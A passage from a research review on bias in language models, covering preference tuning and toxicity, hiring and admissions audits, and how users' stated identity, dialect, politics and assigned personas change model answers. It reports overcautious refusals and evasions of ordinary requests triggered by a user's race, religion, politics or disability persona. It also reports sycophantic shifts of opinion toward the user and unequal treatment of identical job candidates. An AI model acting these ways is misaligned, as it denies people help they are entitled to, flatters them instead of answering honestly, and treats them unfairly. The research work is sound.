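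The tuned model gives less biased answers when it reads the ambiguous word "black" as a race. The interventions don't show why, because two explanations predict this result. The model may have a racial stereotype that it suppresses once it recognises race. Or it may merely have negative associations with the colour, in which case the intervention reduces the bias by replacing a question about colours with one about people.

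Sun and colleagues propose that recognising race activates a safeguard, but they did not locate it in the network. The behaviour of newer models shows some sign of one. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic how far to trust a person's report. Refusals to judge the person cited race if the description was "Black", but not if it was "Indigenous" or the Spanish word "negro". Caution that depends on particular words would not apply when a prompt evokes a stereotype without them, which may be why Hofmann and colleagues' dialect test still found one. But Sun and colleagues tested only one family of models, and only the words "black" and "white", which are unusual in naming both colours and races.

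### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1

Political leanings allow a similar comparison without the ambiguity about colour. Tam studied a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic text. It comes from a linear probe trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The probe worked best at layer 18. Given one tweet from each party, it would give the Republican one the higher score about 93.5% of the time. The partisan score of any text is:

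s = h · w

Here h is the list of activations at layer 18 and w is the direction the probe found. Multiplying h and w number by number and adding up the results gives the score s. Positive scores are on the Republican side and negative scores are on the Democratic side.

Tam gave the base and tuned models 84 unfinished sentences about political issues, history, science and everyday matters. The base model's scores ranged from −0.500 to 1.253, while the tuned model's ranged from −0.011 to 0.388. The standard deviation fell from 0.235 to 0.07.

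The text changed in a similar way. A sentence beginning with the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had the highest score in the base model. The base model continued it in the organisation's own voice, while the tuned model described the foundation as conservative and listed its positions. The base model wrote that Medicare for All, a proposal for public health insurance, would be a disaster, while the tuned model explained the proposal. Both models gave much the same advice on cooking a steak.

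The narrower range is hard to interpret, because Tam took the direction from the tuned model and applied it to the base model. She warns against reading the base model's scores as Republican or Democratic, since nobody has trained a probe on its own activations. The prompt format could also affect the range. A tuned model usually reads a prompt between markers that show whose turn it is, and *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that chat training creates features tied to these markers. If the activations came from a marker that every prompt shares, they would look more alike even if tuning had not changed the model's politics.

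The tuned model's average score was 0.169, on the Republican side, although its text was balanced. Tam used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features to find out why. It splits each score into three parts:

s = constant + Σ (strength of feature × alignment of feature with w) + error

On average, the constant contributed 0.114, the features 0.041 and the error 0.013. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it can't reflect a position on any issue. Tam attributes it to the autoencoder's training on tweets from Congress. This can't be the whole explanation, because Democratic tweets averaged −0.086 on the same scale and Republican ones 0.080, and no mixture of the two averages 0.114. Most of the features' contribution came from one feature that responds to numbered lists, citations and formal language. The tuned model writes in this style, and the tweets that activated the feature most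 strongly were mostly by Republicans. A score on a political probe can therefore reflect a text's format as well as its politics.

Tam also identified five features that respond to recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or advocacy on abortion and guns. All five were inactive in the tuned model on all 84 prompts. However, they had been active only occasionally in the base model, and one of them also responded to prompts about healthy breakfasts and buying a car. The larger change was in the number of different features active across all the prompts, which fell from 706 in the base model to 244 in the tuned one.

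### Steering the base and tuned models

To test whether these features affect what the models write, Tam steered both models on 12 prompts. The base model wrote that federal diversity programmes were a joke when steered strongly toward the feature for attacks on Biden, and that they were a moral imperative when steered just as strongly toward a feature for progressive advocacy. In both cases the tuned model wrote about what the programmes are designed to do, with only a slight change of emphasis.

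Tam concludes that tuning left the partisan direction in place but severed its connection to the text. She takes the fact that steering moved the partisan score by the same amount in both models as a sign that the tuned model's representations still respond. But adding a fixed direction to a list of numbers changes its score by a fixed amount in any network, so only the difference in the text is informative. "Severed" may also be too strong. In earlier work that Tam describes, changes along the full partisan direction did alter the tuned model's political text, though not always as expected, so tuning seems to have weakened the connection rather than removed it.

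The direction is not itself a bias. A model needs some representation of partisanship to describe the Heritage Foundation as conservative, and it needs to know which arguments belong to which side to summarize a debate neutrally. The lean in the output did disappear on Tam's open-ended prompts, but results from other formats are needed to tell whether it disappeared everywhere.

Many studies find that tuned models lean left. Tam suggests that this may be a product of the studies' agree-or-disagree questionnaires and not a sign of an underlying orientation. In her account, the model can't choose a balanced answer, so it falls back on a default, and the defaults happen to match positions scored as progressive. The near-total approval of Biden that Santurkar and colleagues found could be an example, since it came from a multiple-choice survey.

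Her results fit this explanation but don't test it, because all her prompts were open-ended. Giving the same model both kinds of prompt would be a better check. Even if the explanation is right, the lean can still do harm. Many applications require a model to choose a label or a rating, and a consistent default in one direction biases those choices, whatever the model writes when it can qualify its answer. The results come from one small model, and Tam notes that a model tuned with PPO might behave differently from Llama 3.1.

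### How DPO reduces toxicity

The studies of Llama compare finished models, so they can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of the rest of the training. Researchers studying toxic language isolated those effects by running DPO themselves on models that had only been pretrained. Toxicity in these studies means insults, swearing and sexual content, which an automated classifier scores from 0 to 1.

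Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They focused on its neurons, thousands of small units in each layer that add to the activations. With x as the incoming activations, a layer's neurons together add:

Σ mᵢ · vᵢ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

Each neuron i has two fixed lists of weights, kᵢ and vᵢ. The first determines how strongly the neuron responds to x. The neuron then adds vᵢ multiplied by the strength of that response, mᵢ. The function f turns strongly negative inputs into values close to zero.

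Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then looked for neurons whose vᵢ pointed in the probe's direction. Several of these neurons made swear words or insults more likely. When they subtracted one such neuron's vᵢ from the activations at the last layer, the model's average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

Next, Lee and colleagues ran DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of sentences from Wikipedia. Toxicity fell to 0.208, yet the weights barely changed, including those of the toxic neurons. Many tiny adjustments in earlier layers had added up to a shift in the activations, which now triggered the toxic neurons less strongly. They call this shift an *offset* and conclude that DPO bypasses the ability to produce toxic text instead of removing it.

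Lee and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the reference model explains why the changes were so small and so widely spread, though they did not test this by varying the penalty. Earlier work on ordinary fine-tuning, which has no such penalty, had found larger changes concentrated in the last layers.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the reduction in toxicity comes from the toxic neurons. They ran DPO on GPT-2 Medium and three newer models, then patched selected neurons in each original model with the activations they had after DPO. If DPO works mainly by making toxic neurons less active, patching those neurons alone should reproduce most of the drop in toxicity.

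| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Patching 256 toxic neurons | Patching four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

Patching the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 24% of DPO's effect on toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral and only about 3% in the other two models. The rest came from small shifts across the network. Between 52% and 58% of neurons changed in ways that reduced toxicity, and the others changed in ways that increased it. The reductions slightly outweighed the increases.

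The four groups in the last column contain all the neurons whose change reduced toxicity. Yang and colleagues sorted them by whether they point towards or away from toxicity and by whether their response was positive or negative before DPO. In general, DPO turned down the neurons that point towards toxicity and turned up those that point away from it. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO in two models and slightly less in the other two. This is partly to be expected, because the groups make up more than half of all neurons and leave out every neuron whose change increased toxicity.

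Yang and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids that selection. They shifted the responses of 55% of the neurons in each original model by 1%. They chose each neuron's direction from the probe and used no information from DPO. In all four models, toxicity fell at least as far as it had after DPO, although the text scored somewhat lower on a measure of language quality. Many small changes are therefore enough to greatly reduce toxicity.

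Both studies find that DPO makes tiny, widespread changes and leaves the toxic neurons' weights almost intact, but they disagree about how those changes reduce toxicity. Lee and colleagues thought the changes worked mainly by keeping the toxic neurons from activating, whereas Yang and colleagues show that most of the effect comes from other neurons. Andrew Lee was first author on the earlier study and co-wrote the later one, which partly corrects his own account.

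The later account depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2 Medium, the same neuron could reduce toxicity along one and increase it along another, so the neurons no longer sorted cleanly into the four groups. Neither study measured stereotypes. Yang and colleagues expect a similar pattern for biased and unbiased text but leave testing it to future work. The results may not apply to bias, because a politely worded stereotype contains no insult and may depend on quite different neurons.

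In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) report that DPO and similar methods leave toxic directions that a probe can still detect. They propose training the model so that its activations for toxic text resemble those for harmless text. Some safety tuning also acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer.

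### Differences between tuning methods

These results might not apply to other methods of preference tuning. Sinha and colleagues compared six methods on small models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families. The methods were PPO, DPO, GRPO, ORPO, SimPO (a variant of DPO without a reference model) and KTO (which learns from single answers marked good or bad). For each tuned model, they trained probes to tell preferred answers from rejected ones.

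The preferred answers became easier to distinguish after KTO and GRPO, while PPO and SimPO had little effect on this. After DPO and ORPO, they became harder to distinguish in Llama and Qwen. Sinha and colleagues looked for the reason with a *crosscoder*, a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns features from two models at once. DPO had changed the direction of many of the shared features, while ORPO had weakened them.

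The effects also varied by model. ORPO sharply reduced the activity of a selected feature in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM3. It also lowered the average rating of Llama's ordinary answers from 6.33 to 2.12, so the internal changes in Llama may reflect a failed training run. The study measured how well activations separate good answers from bad ones, not how they represent social groups, and it didn't test whether the internal changes caused any change in behaviour. It also started from models their developers had already tuned, so it can't show what these methods do to a base model.

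## Reversed biases in decisions about people

Many tuned models favour women and Black people in decisions such as whom to interview for a job. Experiments on human employers have usually found a bias against Black applicants, so researchers often call the models' bias a reversal. Strictly, it is a reversal only if the same model disfavoured those groups before tuning, and few studies have tested this.

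### The paired design

The standard method comes from labour economics. Researchers make two copies of an application, change only the name or the stated group, and count how often each copy gets a favourable decision. The qualifications are identical, so a consistent difference must come from the change. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Those with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A later experiment sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

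Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, replaced the employers with language models. Their measure is:

gap = ( pairs where only the white applicant succeeds − pairs where only the Black applicant succeeds ) / all pairs

Pairs in which both applicants succeed or both fail do not affect the gap between the two groups' success rates. GPT-3.5, for example, advanced only the white applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of white applicants.

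### Admissions to a law class

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023), from Anthropic, gave an early sign of a reversal. In its prompts, a law professor with few places asks whether to admit a student. Each prompt gives the student's race, sex, entrance exam score and grades, taken from a survey of 27,000 American law students. The researchers described every student once as Black and once as white, and compared the model's probability of answering "yes".

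They tested RLHF models of eight sizes and saved each one at several points in the same training run, from 50 to 1,000 steps, so the amount of preference tuning varied while the base model and the feedback data stayed the same. They also tried three prompts. The first contained only the question, the second added that the decision must not depend on race or gender, and the third also had the model reason about fairness before it answered. The table gives approximate results for the largest model (175 billion parameters) in percentage points, where negative numbers mean bias against Black students.

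| Prompt | After 50 steps | Gap reaches zero | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | −15 | Never | −3 (800 steps) |
| With instruction | −15 | 600 steps | +10 (1,000 steps) |
| With instruction and reasoning | −5 | 200 steps | +7 (800 steps) |

After 50 steps of RLHF, the instruction made almost no difference. More RLHF without the instruction removed most of the bias but didn't reverse it. The model favoured Black students only with both the instruction and more RLHF.

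Ganguli and colleagues point out that RLHF makes models better at following instructions, which explains why the instruction began to work. It doesn't explain the overshoot, because a model that followed the instruction perfectly would show no bias in either direction. The instruction may have acted less as a rule than as a cue that pushed answers in one direction. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) gives this view some support, arguing that models are not sensitive to moral differences and do not use feedback effectively when they correct themselves.

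On a test of stereotypes, the same models' bias shrank without reversing. One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is "can't be determined". More RLHF lowered the bias score with every version of the prompt, and the instruction lowered it further. The bias may not have reversed because the test includes a neutral answer that a model can choose to avoid the stereotype, whereas the admissions prompt requires a yes or no.

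### Seventy kinds of decision

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) extended the method to 70 decisions, including loans, visas, parole and organ transplants. They varied the person in each decision across every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, and gave the resulting 9,450 prompts to Anthropic's Claude 2.

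Differences in percentage points can mislead when a model says yes to almost everyone, because there is little room for one group to do better. Tamkin and colleagues therefore used log odds. With p as the probability of "yes", the score for a group is the average difference in

log( p / (1 − p) )

between that group and a baseline, which was a white man of 60. A score of zero means no difference. If the baseline person has an even chance, a score of +1 raises it to 73%.

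Claude 2 favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups over the baseline. It disfavoured people over 60 compared with younger people. When a name replaced the explicit label, the preference by race became much smaller, and for Black people it was no longer statistically significant. Rewriting the prompts in other styles didn't change the direction of any of these differences, though emotional wording tended to increase them and a formal list of facts reduced them.

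Several added instructions brought the scores close to zero. Two of the most effective were a statement that discrimination is illegal and a request to imagine the profile with all protected characteristics removed. Each reduced the average score to about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance to 54%. A model that gave everyone the same answer would also score zero, so the researchers checked how much the decisions had changed. With each of these two instructions, the new decisions had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones.

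### Company details and selective hiring

These instructions were fragile. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models more than 100 real IT résumés and changed the names and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The gaps were small when the prompt was short. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page.

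The table shows how many percentage points more often each model recommended Black candidates for interview than white candidates, averaged over the four instructions. A negative number means the model recommended white candidates more often. The last column shows the effect of an edit to the model's activations, which Karvonen and Marks could make only in models with public weights.

| Model | Short prompt | With details about Meta | With details and edit |
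|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

The models also tended to favour women, generally by less. Details about General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

The added details also made the models recommend fewer candidates, which explains part of the increase in the gap. Gemma 2 recommended about 95% of candidates with the short prompt and about 80% with the details, but its gap in log odds grew only from 0.10 to 0.13. Mistral's grew from 0.17 to 0.49, so in that model the details strengthened the preference itself.

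When Karvonen and Marks asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, the gap almost disappeared in Gemini and shrank to about 4 points in GPT-4o. The gap grew again when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Under one of the four instructions, GPT-4o then recommended 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of white ones, so Black candidates were twice as likely to be recommended even though the gap was only about 6 points.

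It is unclear why the instructions failed. Two of the four explicitly forbid favouring disadvantaged groups, so vague wording is not the reason. Gemini still favoured Black candidates by 11 points under the longest of these, which warns against replacing one bias with another. Karvonen and Marks suspected that language about diversity on Meta's careers page was responsible, but the gap stayed about the same when they removed it. They conclude that no instruction can anticipate every combination of details that a real prompt might contain. But they didn't run any prompts without an instruction, so they can't say whether the instructions reduced the gap, had no effect or widened it. The last possibility is worth testing, because Ganguli and colleagues saw a model overshoot only when the prompt told it not to discriminate.

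Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the models' stated reasons. The researchers also examined the reasoning Claude 4 Sonnet produced before answering, for the 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's identity. They found no mention of race or gender there either. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because her skills from military IT work were transferable, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because he lacked experience at a modern technology company. A single pair like this could be chance. The evidence of bias is that such differences favoured Black and female candidates overall, which a person reading the explanations one at a time would not notice.

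### Removing race and gender from the activations

The edit works on the activations directly. Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's activations over prompts about white people and over prompts about Black people, and used the difference to define a direction. They did the same for gender. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the two groups:

v′ = v − ( v · u − b ) · u

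Here v is the original list of activations, u is the direction scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint's position along u. The edit applies at every layer and every token. It moves activations on both sides of the midpoint to the same position along u, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart.

The directions came from Tamkin and colleagues' short artificial prompts but also worked on real résumés, even when a college affiliation was the only sign of race. Mistral had favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. After the edit, the gap was about 1 point in the other direction.

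The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. With the details about Meta, it also raised the share of candidates that Gemma 3 12B recommended from 53% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but the model had recommended only 59% of Black candidates before the edit, so recommending white candidates at the same rate would not have raised the total to 67%. Averaging over the instructions also hides some remaining gaps. In the same model, the edit left a 5-point gap in favour of women under one instruction and a 3-point gap in favour of men under another.

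Sun and colleagues reduced bias in the opposite way, by making a model more aware of race. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Race is irrelevant to whether a candidate deserves an interview, so a model can judge candidates just as well without detecting it. In Sun and colleagues' word-pairing test, the model has to recognise the racial meaning to identify why a pairing is offensive.

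### Recent hiring audits

Gao and colleagues ran a much larger audit, with no instruction against bias in the prompts. They tested 14 models on real entry-level job advertisements, asking for a one-word decision about one candidate at a time. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white and male names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct), and four showed no significant racial gap. None of the later models significantly favoured men, and Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points.

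Most of these gaps are smaller than those in Karvonen and Marks' study, but an average can hide how often a name changes the model's answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two candidates different answers in 15% of pairs, favouring the Black candidate about 2,180 times and the white candidate about 1,460 times. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average.

Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes another experiment, in which models rated women and people of colour above white men with the same application. The format of the decision also affects the bias. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* cites a study in which models preferred résumés with women's names when comparing two candidates, but treated men and women more equally when judging each résumé alone. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender in Gao and colleagues'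 audit, but always followed the stereotype in Kumar and colleagues' decision task.

Some of the older biases persist. The Register's *Open source AI models favor men for hiring, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which open models favoured men and recommended equally qualified women for lower-paid jobs. The estimates in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) imply that, across 20 tuned models, a Black candidate had 8% higher odds of selection than an otherwise identical white one and a woman had 13% higher odds than a man, but a candidate who reported a disability had 6% lower odds. For comparison, a review of 169 experiments on human employers found that Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41% fewer.

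### Whether tuning caused the reversal

Most of this evidence comes from finished models. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training first pushed models past neutrality and then, as methods improved, back towards it. OpenAI's models fit this account, since GPT-3.5 favoured white names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names and GPT-5.4-mini favoured neither. But these models also differ in size and pretraining data, and the trend starts from a single model. Tamkin and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks, and Wharton didn't test base models either.

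*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* makes the most direct comparison, using ten pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates across 177 occupations. The candidates differed in qualifications and in stated gender, race and disability, and the researchers used a regression to estimate how much each factor changed the log odds of selection.

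| Factor | Base models | Tuned models | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 times |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 times |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 times |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 times |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 times |

The base models already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates, so on average tuning strengthened an existing preference rather than reversing one. The researchers report that tuning increased the preference by 396% for women and 413% for Black candidates, and worsened the disability penalty by 152%.

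The last two rows suggest that much of this change occurred because tuning made the models respond more strongly to everything in the résumé, since the base models had chosen almost at random. (The study excluded one other base model because it needed too many retries to give valid answers.) Being a woman was worth 0.27 years of work experience in the base models and 0.32 in the tuned ones. Being Black was worth 0.20 years in the base models and 0.24 in the tuned ones. The disability penalty fell from 0.37 years to 0.22. Relative to qualifications, tuning changed the preferences by race and gender only a little. The absolute effects still matter in practice because employers would use the tuned models.

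Like other comparisons of finished models, this one can't isolate the effect of preference tuning. The researchers trace the disability penalty partly to Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning examples, which rarely deal with disability.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) also compares base and tuned models, but it measures how much expertise their answers display when a prompt mentions a person's group and occupation. Tuning generally raised this expertise without changing the order of the groups much. Gemma 2 9B was an exception, as its tuned version showed less expertise in answers to prompts about white people.

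The admissions task is therefore the only one of these experiments in which a model moved from disfavouring a group to favouring it during preference tuning. Ganguli and colleagues varied the number of RLHF steps within one training run, which is good evidence that RLHF caused the change. But the reversal also required an instruction, and the models tested are now several years old.

### Over-correction or redress

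Wharton treats the reversed gap as a possible over-correction, in which training meant to reduce bias creates a new one. Gao and colleagues argue that a hiring tool that favours any group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. Tamkin and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The people who rated Claude's answers may have had different preferences from the median American voter, or the model may have learned to treat some groups more favourably in general from prompts about countering racism and sexism against them.

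Other researchers allow that the gap could be desirable. Ganguli and colleagues write that models "can over-correct", but add that favouring Black students may be appropriate where a decision aims to make up for historical injustice and the law permits it. They don't say which outcome is better. Tamkin and colleagues also leave the question open, and offer their instructions as a way for users and policymakers to control the size of the effect.

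None of these studies presents evidence that a developer intended the gap, and two findings count against the idea that it is a deliberate attempt to make up for discrimination. Models have favoured Black people even when the prompt explicitly ruled this out, which a developer would have little reason to want. The advantage also doesn't extend to every group that faces discrimination, since Claude 2 disfavoured older people and recent models disfavour people with disabilities. Over-generalisation would explain this unevenness if the training data dealt more often with race and gender than with age and disability. Similarly, Ganguli and colleagues found that stereotypes about race and gender were weaker in their own models than those about age and disability, and suspected that people who try to provoke harmful answers during data collection focus more often on race and gender.

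## How a user's prompt changes which bias appears

Researchers who audit a model control what each prompt contains, but ordinary users' prompts vary in ways that can change the answer. Users may mention their age or job, write in their own dialect, use one political side's vocabulary, or ask a new question in an old conversation.

Suppose a user writes, "I'm 82 and I've just bought a laptop. Where do I start?" The user's age can affect the answer in two ways. The model may treat the request as sensitive and hedge or decline, because the prompt resembles questions about age and ability for which training rewarded caution. The model may also use the age to infer who is asking and what kind of answer fits, and so write simpler steps or suggest asking a grandchild.

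A detail added to the prompt can change the starting probabilities or the rewards in the formula for the ideal tuned model. A model can reasonably use evidence about the user, since a beginner and an engineer need different answers to the same question. Using that evidence becomes a bias when the question gives no reason to treat groups differently.

A model sometimes treats a prompt as sensitive just because the prompt mentions a group. In an example from *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama-3-8B declined to respond to the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory.

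### Identity stated outright or implied by dialect

Few users state their race before asking a question, but many write in a way that suggests it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared the effects of stated identity and dialect on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. It asked each model to complete 2,219 fragments of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". In three conditions, the user wrote in standard English and introduced himself as a Black, white or Singaporean man working as a sales executive. In the other three, the user gave no introduction and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or standard English.

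Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete about 1,700 of some 13,200 fragments. Only 38 of these failures were explicit refusals. In the rest, Gemma evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt, which Haq and Saldías call a soft refusal. Gemma gave 630 soft refusals when the user said he was Black (about 29% of the prompts in that condition), 116 with African American English, 95 with standard English and no introduction, and 16 with Singlish. After adjusting for differences between fragments, Haq and Saldías estimate that a user who said he was Black was 7.5 percentage points more likely to get a refusal than one who said he was white.

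Haq and Saldías conclude that users get better results by sounding like members of a group than by saying they belong to it. But the dialect prompts also left out the introduction, so this comparison changes two things at once. Among prompts without an introduction, African American English and standard English produced similar numbers of soft refusals, so dialect made little difference. The white and Singaporean introductions account for the remaining 848 soft refusals, far more than the prompts without an introduction, so introductions of any kind made Gemma less likely to do the task.

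It's also uncertain whether Gemma treated these requests as sensitive. Its replies asking for the full prompt could mean that it misread the fragment as an unfinished message, and the user who said he was white received the most outright refusals (15 of 38). But that misreading alone wouldn't explain why the Black introduction led to so many more evasions than the others.

The introduction also changed the completed sentences. When the user said he was Black or Singaporean, both models were mostly vague about the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., mentioning "legal trouble" or misused campaign funds, but when the instruction was in dialect, they wrote that he had been convicted or had served time in prison. One answer about anarchism in Algeria ended by wishing the Black user luck with his sales work, so the model had clearly used the introduction in writing its answer.

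These results are compatible with the stereotypes that Hofmann and colleagues found with matched guise probing, because a model can judge a speaker harshly when asked to describe them and still complete their sentence.

The results also depend on how a prompt signals the user's identity. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), results for the same group varied widely between cues on two of the tasks. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) tested models on standard questions in different writing styles, and scores fell by up to 25% for styles associated with people who hadn't finished high school. Some of that drop may come from less clear wording rather than assumptions about the writer.

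### Refusals that depend on the user's politics

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) showed early on, in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, that a model may refuse one user and help another with the same request. They gave GPT-3.5 a short biography at the start of each conversation, then asked for something politically contentious, such as an argument for nationalising all major industries.

| Request | Refused when the user is conservative | Refused when the user is liberal |
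|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 44% | 76% |
| Left-leaning | 68% | 40% |

GPT-3.5 was more likely to refuse a request for an argument that the user would probably disagree with. Both routes seem to contribute, since the biography is evidence about the user's politics, and a mismatch with those politics makes the request look more sensitive. The overall rates are a poor guide to how often GPT-3.5 refused in general, because Li and colleagues kept only requests that it had refused for some trial users and accepted for others.

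Even when users didn't mention politics, GPT-3.5's refusals to Black, female and younger users were closer in pattern to its refusals to liberals. The more Republican an American football team's real fans were, the more closely GPT-3.5's refusals to users who supported that team resembled its refusals to conservatives, with a correlation of 0.42. ChatGPT wrote the users' biographies, only five for each group, so they reflect its associations with each group and are not a fair sample of real people.

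Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 longer, more natural conversations with six current systems. A scripted user revealed a view over several messages of small talk, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two judge models scored each answer from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An answer that set out both sides without taking a view counted as a refusal.

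The table gives the results for abortion. There were five types of user, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and the shift is the average change in score per step towards the liberal end.

| System | Refused | Shift per step | Answers used to estimate the shift | Refused more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | 649 | Conservatives |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 | 65 | Liberals |
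| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 | 122 | Neither |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 | 178 | Conservatives |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 | 135 | Conservatives |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | – | 0 | Neither |

GPT-5.5 answered almost everyone and adjusted its position to the user. Its average position ranged from 8.40 for strong liberals to 4.82 for strong conservatives. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and in 3% of its answers to everyone else. The positions it gave conservatives leaned toward their views in some answers and away from them in others. When the user revealed no view, Claude refused every time, so an audit with neutral prompts would have missed this difference.

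The systems adjusted to users when little was at stake. All six moved towards the user's opinion on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six kept the same position whoever was asking.

The shifts for every system except GPT-5.5 come from a small minority of answers, and only GPT-5.5's shift on abortion remains under the most pessimistic assumption about how the systems would have answered the questions they refused. The refusal rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. Many people would call a balanced summary a good answer to a question about abortion, and developers who want a neutral assistant may be aiming for that. Giving such a summary to some users and an opinion to others is harder to defend.

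Preference tuning is a plausible cause of this sycophancy. But Timoneda points out that an outsider usually can't tell whether training, a developer's hidden instructions or a filter produced a given behaviour. The behaviour can also change between releases. For example, Grok 3 adjusted its answers on abortion to suit liberal users, but Grok 4.3 no longer does.

### Assigned personas

Users often ask a model to play a role, such as a primary school teacher or a sceptical customer. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) tested whether playing a member of a social group makes a model worse at unrelated tasks. They assigned 19 personas to four models and gave the models 24 sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine.

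When asked directly, GPT-3.5 answered that physical disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability. When prompted to answer questions as a physically disabled person, its accuracy was 33% lower on average than when prompted to answer as an able-bodied person. In 58% of its errors as the disabled persona, it declined to answer, often citing the disability. The rest were ordinary mistakes, which a user would have no reason to connect with the persona.

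One of the instructions was to mirror "the knowledge and abilities of this persona". This leads the model to guess what the group can do, and the bias is in that guess. The same instructions caused no significant drop when the persona was a man, a woman or a white person. Adding a request not to make stereotypical assumptions had little or no effect.

Gupta and colleagues found bias in 80% of personas for the main version of GPT-3.5 and 42% for GPT-4-Turbo. That is a low bar, because a persona counted as biased if accuracy fell significantly on one of the 24 datasets. The result for the disabled persona is much stronger, because accuracy fell on nearly all 24.

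Later work suggests caution about the smaller differences. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) finds that small changes to an experiment's set-up alter which personas appear disadvantaged, so a gap in one set-up isn't good evidence of a specific prejudice. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), personas had very little effect on how newer models such as GPT-OSS classified text. The models did better for some demographic groups than for others, with or without a persona. A role is easier to separate from classifying text than from demonstrating mathematical ability, so the small effect on classification doesn't show that the older problem has gone.

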